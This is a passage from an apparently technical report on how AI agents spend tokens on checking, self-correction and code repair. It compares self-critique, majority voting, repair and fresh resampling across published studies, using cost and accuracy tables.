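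File size explains much of that association. The median file had 2,146 lines in the lowest-rated group and 128 in the highest. After the researchers adjusted for size, the link between CodeHealth and cost was no longer statistically significant. The cost of fixing depended more on how many comments the reviewers had made.

Separating the two costs changes the arithmetic of repair. Suppose that checking an answer costs *k* and rewriting it costs *w*. Every task needs one check, and every repair round needs a rewrite and another check. With the assumptions of the earlier model, in which a first attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a repair round with probability *r*, average spending after the first draft is

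*k* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *k*)/*r*.

At *p* = 60% and *r* = 40%, tasks average one repair round, which means two checks and one rewrite. If a check costs 0.85*C* and a rewrite costs 0.15*C*, where *C* is the cost of the first attempt, average spending after the draft is 1.85*C*, of which rewriting accounts for 0.15*C*. A model that never made a mistake would still spend 0.85*C* on the first check, unless the developer trusted it enough to skip checking.

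A more careful first attempt avoids repair rounds but still needs an initial check. A new draft written to replace a failed one also needs its own check. If checking costs much more than writing, repairing a draft and starting over cost almost the same, so the better choice is usually whichever is more likely to succeed.

When a language model does the checking, most of the tokens used for correction can therefore go to checking. The pull-request figures support this directly, while the ChatDev figures are consistent with it but cannot confirm it. Running an existing test suite, by contrast, uses no tokens, and the model only has to read the report. In Bai and colleagues' runs, where agents could use such tests, validation took half as many rounds as the fix phase.

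Outside programming, checking can also cost more than writing. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), the cheapest generators wrote a false news article for about 0.1 cents, while having an agent fact-check it cost more than 20 cents. The gap is partly due to pricing, because the researchers charged the checker's tokens at the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more expensive model than those generators, and added a charge for every web search. But checking also takes more work, since a claim invented in one sentence can take several searches to disprove.

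The number of tokens used for checking is also hard to predict. With Qwen3.6-35B, 103 of the 465 pull requests had at least one review that the program had to cut short, nearly always because the reviewer was stuck repeating unproductive steps. The median token use for these pull requests was 2.6 times that of the others. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also found that two of their tools limited the number of lines they returned but not the length of each line, and that the tool for displaying changes had no limit at all. Automatically generated files can contain lines of several million characters, and one design reviewer that received such oversized results read 1.8 million tokens, at least a hundred times the normal amount for a similar change. The researchers fixed the tools and repeated the affected runs, so this error does not affect their published shares.

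### Which shares carry over to other agents

Security agents divide their tokens differently again. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) examined 200 runs in which four agents searched open-source C and C++ programs for flaws and tried to write inputs that would trigger them. The agents used 43.1% of their tokens to find and understand the relevant code. The next largest share, 17.3%, went to reasoning about possible vulnerabilities and how to trigger them.

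The shares varied even among agents that used the same model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, understanding code took 60.3% of the tokens for the agent EnIGMA but 39.7% for OpenCode. A third agent, Cybench, spent the most on reasoning about vulnerabilities. All the agents worked on the same ten tasks, so the differences must come largely from each agent's design, such as its tools and how it shortens its history, and partly from variation between runs.

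How researchers label the work can matter as much. An agent that opens a file may be learning how the program works or testing an idea about a particular flaw. Lu and Chen initially counted many searches that tested such ideas as general code understanding. After they redrew the boundary, 9.5% of the labels changed and the share for understanding code fell from 55.8% to 43.1%, though the agents' token use was the same. Two people later labelled a random sample of 200 steps, and their agreed labels matched the revised ones 94% of the time. That agreement shows the final definitions are usable, but another team could reasonably draw the boundary elsewhere and report a different share.

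Systems that divide work among several agents can use many of their tokens on coordination. In Yin and colleagues' software-development tests, AgentOrchestra's planning agent used 67.2% of the system's tokens. *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that used about half of its tokens on solving the puzzles and the rest on designing the team of agents and deciding which one should act next. The activity that uses the most tokens varies by system, and was planning in AgentOrchestra but code review in ChatDev.

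The high cost of rereading is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere, since any long-running agent builds up a history to resend. Studying existing code is also likely to be expensive in any large project. It took 30% of the rounds in Sonnet 4.5's bug-fixing runs and 43% of the tokens in the security runs, and it was a large part of the reviewers' work on the pull requests. ChatDev had no such stage because it started each project without any code.

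The shares of tokens spent on review, planning and coordination mostly depend on the designer's choices, such as how many reviewers to use and whether they inspect every answer. Someone building a different agent would need to measure its token use directly. To decide when repair is worthwhile, they would also need to count the tokens for the first draft, checks and rewrites separately.

### When a large review bill is worth paying

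Review may account for a large share of tokens only because the first draft used few. If ChatDev had written its initial code with half the tokens and everything else had stayed the same, the share for review would have risen from 59% to 62%. The total number of tokens would have fallen, and the reviews would have been just as useful.

Reviews that find no faults can also be worthwhile. Suppose that 95% of first attempts are correct, that review leads to a successful repair for 80% of the wrong ones, and that each wrong answer that reaches the user costs 50 times as much as a first attempt (50*C*). Review then prevents an average loss of

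0.05 × 0.8 × 50*C* = 2*C*

per task. It would be worth paying almost 2*C* for review and repair together, which is about two thirds of the total spending, even though 19 out of 20 drafts had nothing wrong with them. If a wrong answer cost only 5*C*, the same review would be worth just 0.2*C*. Measuring the share of tokens cannot distinguish between these cases.

Nor does a low share for correction show that an agent is efficient. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, Yin and colleagues compared how much of each system's work went into correction with how many tasks it solved:

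| Agent system | Share of steps spent on correction | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| OWL | 1.6% | 10% |
| SWE-agent | 15.4% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 36.4% | 49% |
| AgentOrchestra | 45.1% | 3% |

OWL made few corrections because it did not detect its errors, while AgentOrchestra made many and still solved almost nothing. Both lacked a tool that the more successful systems used to put their changes into the required format, so we can't tell from their low scores whether more or less correction would have helped.

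A better test is to add a review step to an agent and measure the change in both its cost and its success rate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, using seven coding models on selected tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one group of designs, a separate and usually cheaper model inspected the finished work, ran its own checks and reported any problems to the main agent. In another, when the main agent tried to finish, the program rejected its work without identifying a fault and told it to continue.

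| Design | Added cost, Terminal-Bench | Added accuracy, Terminal-Bench | Added cost, SWE-bench Verified | Added accuracy, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewer | 13–25% | 5.9–9.5 points | 0–4% | 3.9–6.6 points |
| Rejection without a diagnosis | 60–76% | 2.1–6.0 points | 48–56% | 4.1–6.2 points |

These costs cover both checking and revision. The reviewer started without the main agent's long conversation, although some designs gave it a record of that work. Its input tokens cost about a sixth as much as those of Qwen3.7-Max, one of the main models, and its output tokens cost less than a quarter as much. But after one type of rejection, the main agent typically took another 12 to 19 steps, rereading its existing history at each one.

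In one Terminal-Bench task, the main agent wrote a search pattern to find dates in a log, tested it and declared the work finished. The reviewer tried a line where the date came before the network address and found that the pattern missed it. The agent then corrected the pattern and passed the benchmark's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the separate reviewer added so little to the average cost that the same money would have paid for only about one extra attempt for every 25 tasks.

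## Does a model's criticism of its own work repay its tokens?

In most comparisons on mathematics and question answering where both methods use the same number of tokens, a model gets more questions right by answering several times and choosing the most common answer than by criticising its own answers without outside help. Most of the exceptions involve models trained to correct themselves, answers that are easy to check, or experiments that used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising.

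### Gains that relied on the correct answer

Early results looked promising partly because the program running the loop had access to the correct answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the same loop with and without that access. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a question, criticised the answer and tried again, for up to two rounds. The program stopped as soon as the answer was correct if it had access, and otherwise left the model to decide whether to keep its answer.

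| Model and benchmark | First answer | Loop stops when correct | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several facts. If the loop stops once the answer is correct, accuracy can't fall, because the model never gets to change a right answer. Each time the loop continues, that also rules out an option. CommonSenseQA has five options, so guessing randomly among the rest would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds. That would have raised GPT-3.5 to 87.9% and GPT-4 to 91.0% without any criticism. GPT-3.5's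 actual result was only slightly better than these guessing baselines, and GPT-4's was worse.

When the models had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer, they often abandoned correct ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often seem relevant, and a request for criticism makes the model more likely to choose one of them. Accuracy also fell with all three wordings of the request that they tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2.

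A poor first prompt can also make self-correction look better than it is. On a task of writing text with a given set of words, the Self-Refine paper reported that seven model calls raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. However, its correction prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

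Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research published up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that no major study had fairly shown a model improving its answers to general tasks when prompted to criticise itself. Models could usually revise an answer once they had reliable feedback, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. A list of politicians born in New York, for example, can be checked one name at a time. The survey also found that many studies had not compared self-correction with voting or other strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation.

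### How often a model notices its mistakes

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-4 could judge whether answers were correct. The last two columns below, calculated from their results, give the accuracy before correction and the highest accuracy correction could reach, assuming the model fixes every mistake it detects and never makes a correct answer wrong.

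| Benchmark | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers noticed | Accuracy before correction | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93% | 94% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 91.1% | 46.1% | 55% | 76% |
| TheoremQA (university mathematics) | 94.5% | 23.2% | 44% | 57% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67% | 68% |
| CommonSenseQA | 98.7% | 6.0% | 91% | 91% |

GPT-4 accepted nearly all of its own answers on HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, which left almost nothing for a self-correction loop to repair. It judged each answer with just a yes or no, but in a separate test, letting it reason first raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.4%.

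This also explains much of Reflexion's dependence on a good evaluator. Wang and colleagues found that Reflexion beat voting by a large margin when the correct answer was used to control its loop. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, it did only slightly better than with random verdicts. At equal budgets, counting both input and output tokens, Reflexion did worse than voting and worse than a debate between several copies of the model.

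A model that notices its mistakes can still lose accuracy by changing correct answers to wrong ones, and this matters more the better its first attempts are. If it does this to 5% of its correct answers, it has to fix 7.5% of its wrong ones to keep the same accuracy when 60% of its first attempts are right, but 45% when 90% are right.

Wang and colleagues found one task where a model's judgement of its own work was worth the cost: the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts*, a search method, has a model propose partial solutions and judge which ones to pursue. At equal cost, it beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4 but lost to it with GPT-3.5. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, while GPT-4 still proposed the solutions, reduced the cost from $159.87 to $33.53 and the number of puzzles solved from 76 to 72 out of 100.

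### Self-Refine and Reflexion at equal cost

Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions per benchmark and reported no confidence intervals. In July 2026, Mirzaei repeated the comparison with estimates of uncertainty, using the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Mirzaei compared seven methods on each of the two smaller models, and four on the largest, with voting at equal output tokens, making 36 comparisons across the two benchmarks.

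No method was reliably better than voting, and in ten of the 36 comparisons the method was reliably worse. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own answers. These counts are corrected for the number of methods tested on each model and benchmark. A stricter correction across all 36 comparisons leaves two reliable losses, both on MATH-500. A version of Reflexion lost to voting with the 7-billion-parameter model, and Best-of-N, where the model picks its best answer, lost with the 3-billion-parameter model.

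The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Method and benchmark | Output tokens per question | Accuracy | Vote at equal cost | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, GSM8K | 1,374 | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| Self-Refine, MATH-500 | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| Forced Reflexion, GSM8K | 1,885 | 87.3% | 92.9% | −5.5 (−10.2 to −1.2) |
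| Forced Reflexion, MATH-500 | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |

Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single answer from the same model, 88.7% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MATH-500, but used nearly five times as many tokens. On the smaller models, it matched the single answer in three of the four tests and did worse in the fourth.

*Forced Reflexion*, Mirzaei's own variant, always completes three rounds. The published method prompts the model to label its answer correct or incorrect and retries only if the label is "incorrect". The 1.5-billion-parameter model labeled its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so published Reflexion never retried. It still scored well for the number of tokens it used, with 74.0% on GSM8K for 323 tokens, because it generated only one answer and a short verdict. When Mirzaei forced the loop to run, accuracy fell to 71.3% and token use rose to 1,197.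 A vote using that many tokens was right 76.3% of the time.

The 3-billion-parameter model did retry, on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions. Published Reflexion then scored about 1.5 points below voting on each benchmark, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tests of a loop that controls when it runs should record how often it runs, because the final accuracy doesn't show whether it ever started.

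Mirzaei's tests could not reliably detect differences smaller than about five or six points, so they don't rule out small benefits. Mirzaei also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions. This can hurt Self-Refine more than voting, because Self-Refine depends on a single final answer, while a vote can still be correct when a few answers are unfinished. On the 109 questions where every method and sample gave a readable answer, the 7-billion-parameter model's deficit with Self-Refine shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

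The value of self-criticism also depends on the task, because a critique can improve many small things in an essay, while a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where voting isn't possible, so Mirzaei's results do not show that it is a poor use of tokens there.

### Picking the best answer or counting votes

Comparing two different methods leaves some doubt about which part caused the difference in results. Mirzaei removed that doubt for Best-of-N by comparing the model's choice with the most common answer among the same eight answers.

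| Model size and benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer | Questions where they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 of 150 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 of 150 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 of 150 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 of 150 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 of 150 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 of 150 |

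The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three quarters of the time, regardless of what that answer said. By 7 billion parameters, the gap had shrunk to two points or less, which could have been due to chance.

Larger models closed the gap mostly by agreeing with the vote more often. When the 7-billion-parameter model and the vote disagreed and exactly one was right, the model was right in one of five cases on GSM8K (20%) and two of six on MATH-500 (33%). With so few cases, we can't infer much about whether a larger model would do better. To beat the vote, a model would have to be right in more than half of such cases.

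### An agent that knew when to stop

Simhadri's *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (2026) reported a more favourable result for Reflexion. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash with its hidden reasoning turned off, alternating between reasoning and using tools. It could search Wikipedia for HotpotQA and for FEVER, where it had to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. For GSM8K, it had a calculator.

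Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the average number of input and output tokens per task:

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 38.3% (9,162) | 62.2% (3,508) | 75.7% (3,720) |
| Reflexion, up to seven trials | 46.0% (46,567) | 78.4% (18,715) | 84.7% (5,676) |
| Vote among three attempts | 44.4% (27,846) | 63.3% (10,752) | 79.2% (11,434) |
| Model combines three attempts | 42.8% (35,398) | 66.7% (15,037) | 87.7% (13,945) |
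| One revision without new tool use | 39.2% (12,399) | 63.7% (5,996) | 85.9% (4,752) |

Reflexion had the highest accuracy on both search tasks, but the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped when they matched. Simhadri acknowledges that this makes the accuracy and cost look better than they would in real use. The advantage is especially large on FEVER, which has only three possible labels. Replacing each wrong label once with a random choice between the other two would have raised accuracy from 62.2% to 81.1%, higher than Reflexion's 78.4%. A fairer comparison would also have let fresh attempts stop at the correct answer.

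Simhadri's curves of accuracy against budget need similar caution. Simhadri sorts the tasks after the run by how many tokens each used, from fewest to most, then plots the accuracy on as many tasks as fit within each budget. In one FEVER run, Reflexion got every task in the lowest 40% right on its first trial, so the low-budget end of its curve covers only tasks that turned out to be easy, which a developer can't select in advance. On the 10% of tasks that used the most tokens, Reflexion averaged nearly seven trials and solved 24%.

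The extra trials did help with some hard tasks. In that run, out of 500 FEVER tasks, Reflexion solved 40 that no other method solved. On HotpotQA it solved 11 such tasks, but voting solved 12 that no other method did, using fewer tokens.

The single revision is the better evidence for self-criticism because it didn't rely on knowing the correct answer. The model reread its attempt, judged whether it was right and rewrote the answer if necessary. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 10.2 points while using 28% more tokens. It was also more accurate than a vote among three attempts, which used more than twice as many tokens.

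However, the first attempts may have been unusually easy to improve. Mirzaei's 7-billion-parameter model got about 90% of its GSM8K questions right when it answered once, compared with 75.7% for the Gemini agent. The two studies used different samples of questions, but such a large gap suggests that the agent's format or its limit of 512 output tokens per call caused some of the errors. The revision raised scores by only about one point on HotpotQA and FEVER, where the model could not look up anything new.

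Having the Gemini model combine three attempts also beat voting on GSM8K, by 8.5 points. Mirzaei found the opposite for Best-of-N, but the Gemini model could use the attempts to work out a new answer instead of having to pick one.

### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on MATH with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using a prompt that said the first solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first answer to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%.

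Simpler training on examples of successful corrections had little effect, because the model mostly learned to leave its first answer alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, led to the same habit. SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. The second trains both answers and gives the second one a reward of

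*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The model earns a bonus for fixing a mistake and a penalty for spoiling a correct answer.

In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answered 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder of 1, which reduced the product to 24, and correctly answered 3.

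Most of the improvement on MATH came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, training Gemini 1.0 Pro did more to improve the repairs themselves, and the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

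Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using 32 answers per problem. Voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half the budget for first answers and half to revise each one raised it by 10.5 points. This comparison counts answers, not tokens, so it leaves out the tokens used to reread the first solutions. A model trained only to give good first answers was right 61.8% of the time without revision. SCoRe gained 2.6 points over that model by writing two answers instead of one.

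Later work has also trained models to judge their answers. Mirzaei cites *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in which a model of about 7 billion parameters beat majority voting after such training. Mirzaei's model of the same size, without this training, only matched majority voting, which suggests that the training explains the improvement.

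### Reasoning models

Many newer models already check and revise their work while reasoning, before giving a first answer. Kamoi and colleagues mention OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as an early model trained to recognise and fix its mistakes in this way. The tokens for this checking are part of the first attempt, so another round of criticism is worthwhile for such models only if it improves the answer enough to justify the extra tokens.

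In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested self-criticism in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On a 30-question mathematics competition, voting among independent answers beat repeated revision when both used the same number of answers. Simply asking a model to answer again also worked better than asking it to find problems with its previous answer.

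The main reason seems to be that the models explored too little once they had seen an earlier answer. On one competition problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth attempts used the same faulty shortcut and both got 147. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming problems, so prompt length was not the main cause.

Gu and colleagues also found that the models used fewer reasoning tokens when they could see an earlier answer. Eight revisions can therefore use fewer output tokens than eight independent answers, and the study does not show which approach would perform better if both used the same number of tokens.

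*The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared revising one answer in sequence with voting among several independent answers, giving both the same number of tokens. With Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, revision beat voting by 6.6 to 8.9 points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. The experiment forced the model to use its full budget, which would prevent the short, cursory revisions that Gu and colleagues observed. Voting also splits the budget, leaving fewer tokens for reasoning in each answer, which could matter on hard questions. The result is an exception to the pattern in Mirzaei's study, but it comes from one model on one benchmark.

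A model can combine the two approaches by writing several independent drafts, then reading them all and producing a final answer. *Learning to Refine* (2025) found that this consistently beat a single attempt on competition mathematics, with larger average gains for models of at least 14 billion parameters. However, the single attempt used far fewer tokens, so the comparison did not control for token use.

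A search found no equal-cost tests of self-criticism on the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Developers who use these models can run Mirzaei's fixed-answer test on their own tasks if the answers are short enough to be tallied and the correct answers to some questions are known. If the model's choice is correct on more than half of the questions where it and the vote disagree and one of them is right, the model's judgement adds something that counting does not.

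## With test results to go on, is it better to repair or to start again?

A failed test gives a model information that it can't get by criticising its own work, and most models can use it to fix some of their faulty programs. But starting again also solves some of these problems, and a fresh attempt usually takes fewer tokens than a repair. In an experiment where both methods stopped at the first success, models with up to 3 billion parameters solved more problems by starting again, and a 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Repair looks better with stronger models and with errors that show where the fault is, such as a database query that won't run.

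### Repairs and fresh samples in 2023

Olausson and colleagues compared repairing with starting again by allowing each method the same number of programs. In the repair method, the model first wrote several independent drafts. If none passed the tests, it read each draft with its error message, explained the fault and wrote a new version. Two drafts with ten repairs each make 22 programs, so they were compared with 22 fresh drafts.

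With that plan, GPT-4's pass rate was 0.97 times its rate with fresh programs. The test used 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark that ranges from introductory exercises to competition puzzles. With ten drafts and one repair of each, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs, though half the programs in that plan were still fresh attempts. Writing more drafts consistently helped, but repairing the same draft more times often did not. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

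Counting only the programs written favours repair, because the model also writes an explanation for each repair, which this count leaves out. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison by counting all the tokens the models wrote. The pattern was similar, but repair did somewhat worse when the model worked on one draft at a time and stopped at the first success. This count still left out the tokens the models read.

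The explanations turned out to limit how well repair worked. Replacing a model's own explanation with a better one raised the share of repairs that passed:

| Model writing the repair | Problems | Its own explanation | GPT-3.5's | GPT-4's | A person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | HumanEval | 9.1% | 20.1% | 39.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | APPS | 4.7% | – | 11.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 40 failed APPS programs | 33.3% | – | – | 52.6% |

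When a stronger model explained the errors, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 did better at every budget by repairing programs than by sampling new ones. But these budgets count a GPT-4 token the same as a token from a cheaper model, and a developer who could pay for GPT-4's explanations could also ask it to write the program.

For the last row of the table, 16 people, mostly graduate students, each explained the faults in five programs. They could read GPT-4's explanations first, so their advice was not independent of the model's. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the people's 80. In one problem, a program had to name the winner of an election, the candidate with more votes than any other. The faulty program also required the winner to have more than half of all the votes. GPT-4 suggested requiring at least half instead, which would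 not have fixed the mistake.

Each person received a $15 gift card, or $3 per explanation. At the Opus 5.5 price given earlier, $3 buys 150,000 output tokens, enough for many fresh attempts at a short program.

### Choosing which draft to repair

Olausson and colleagues set the number of drafts and repairs in advance. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced REx, a method that chooses what to try next after each failure. REx can have the model repair any of the failed programs or start again, which it represents as repairing an empty program.

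For each option, REx keeps a probability distribution for the chance that the next repair will succeed:

Beta(1 + *Ch*, 1 + *C*(1 − *h*) + *N*).

Here *h* is the share of tests the program passes, *N* is the number of failed repairs of that program so far, and *C* sets how much weight the test results get. The average of this distribution is (1 + *Ch*)/(2 + *C* + *N*). The paper prints 2*C* instead of *C* in the denominator, which does not match the distribution. An empty program has no test results, so its *C* terms are zero. REx draws one random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw.

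The project's web page, *REx*, describes a simple case. The model has written two drafts, one passing 80% of the tests and the other 60%. It repaired the better draft, but the new version passes none. With *C* = 20, a setting that worked well in the experiments, the options are:

| Next step | Failures so far | Distribution | Average | Chance that REx chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the 80% draft again | 1 | Beta(17, 6) | 0.74 | about 84% |
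| Repair the 60% draft | 0 | Beta(13, 9) | 0.59 | about 14% |
| Start again | 2 | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | about 2% |
| Repair the 0% version | 0 | Beta(1, 21) | 0.05 | almost none |

REx will probably try to repair the 80% draft again. If the repair fails, REx counts a failure against the draft, which lowers the draft's average, and adds the new version to the list. After seven failed repairs, the 80% draft's average falls just below that of the 60% draft, which hasn't been repaired yet. If no draft passes any tests, starting again has the highest average until it has failed 20 times.

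The averages are useful for ranking the options but are far too optimistic as forecasts. In Olausson and colleagues' experiments, only about 11% of GPT-4's repairs on APPS succeeded. A high test score can also mislead, because a program that uses the wrong method may pass every easy test.

Tang and colleagues compared REx with simpler plans, such as always repairing the best draft or repairing a fixed number of drafts in turn. Using GPT-4, REx needed about half as many model calls on competition-level APPS problems and between a half and a fifth as many on 38 software-verification tasks. The reduction was smaller on 40 visual puzzles. REx needed no fewer calls on introductory APPS problems, and even on the hard tasks it usually solved only modestly more problems. These figures count only calls, so they leave out the extra text the model reads when it repairs a draft.

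*TGPR* (2025) later used a similar search only to produce training examples, on the grounds that checking several candidates at every step would take too much computation once the model was deployed. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) trains a separate model to assess from the content of each proposed repair whether it is worth pursuing, instead of relying on test scores alone.

### Newer models, with up to four repairs

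In April 2026, Arimbur tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025. Each had one attempt at every problem and up to four repairs.

| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, after repairs | MBPP, first attempt | MBPP, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
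| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 92.2% |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds. Weaker models in the 2023 experiments had gained little from repair. Arimbur attributes the change to better instruction-following and a better understanding of error messages.

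A large gain from repair can also mean that the first attempt was needlessly bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval partly because its reasoning sometimes got mixed up with its code, so the program that extracted the code made mistakes. Qwen3 32B had the same problem when Arimbur turned its reasoning on. Its first-attempt score dropped from 87.8% to 75.0%, and its gain rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but it finished lower, at 89.0% instead of 92.7%. Better formatting instructions or a better extraction program might have prevented many of those failures.

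How often repair worked depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models fixed about 77% of name errors, where a program uses a variable or function that does not exist, and about 66% of syntax errors. They fixed only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but gives the wrong result. On MBPP, where the programs are shorter, the models fixed about 63% of failed assertions.

Asking the model to reason about the error before fixing it seemed to help. Over two repair rounds, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points with this instruction and 6.7 with a plain request for a fix. Some of that difference is noise, since the model gained 8.0 points over two rounds with the plain request in the main experiment. The extra reasoning also uses an unreported number of tokens.

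### Recounting the tokens

Arimbur also compared repair with five independent samples on HumanEval and concluded that repair always used fewer tokens. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems with repair, using 112,000 tokens, and 90.9% with independent samples, using 231,000.

These totals are not directly comparable, because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the resampling total appears to include all five samples for every problem, even when the first was correct. The token counts support this reading. If resampling had stopped at the first correct program, Llama 3.3 70B would have made at most about 276 calls, averaging at least 840 tokens each. At that rate, the 164 first attempts in the repair experiment alone would have used 137,000 tokens, more than repair used in total.

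If the total does include all five samples, one pass through the problems took about 46,000 tokens, or 282 per problem. Repair used 112,000 tokens in total, which leaves about 66,000 for the repairs themselves. Llama 3.3 70B failed 28 problems on its first attempt, and Arimbur's round-by-round results imply 72 repair calls in all. The average repair call therefore used about 910 tokens, more than three times as many as a fresh attempt.

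Resampling that stopped at success would have needed at most 28 more attempts in each of the four remaining rounds. Those 112 attempts would bring its total to about 78,000 tokens. The last column of this table gives the same estimate for all four models in the comparison:

| Model | Repair | Five fresh samples, as reported | Fresh samples, stopping at success (estimated upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
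| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8%, 195,000 tokens | 79.9%, 219,000 tokens | 101,000 tokens |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3%, 112,000 tokens | 90.9%, 231,000 tokens | 78,000 tokens |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6%, 155,000 tokens | 86.0%, 255,000 tokens | 101,000 tokens |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7%, 102,000 tokens | 92.7%, 223,000 tokens | 66,000 tokens |

The estimates assume that a first fresh sample fails as often as the first attempt in the repair experiment, and that attempts at unsolved problems are average in length. But hard problems probably need longer programs. If attempts at them took twice as many tokens, the figure for Llama 3.3 70B would rise to about 109,000, nearly the same as the figure for repair.

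On these estimates, fresh samples would have used fewer tokens than repair with all four models, but repair solved four more problems with Llama 3.3 70B and six more with Scout. For Llama 3.3 70B, solving those four problems would have taken about 34,000 extra tokens. That would have been enough for about eight more fresh attempts at each of the 15 problems that resampling had left unsolved, and some of those attempts might have succeeded.

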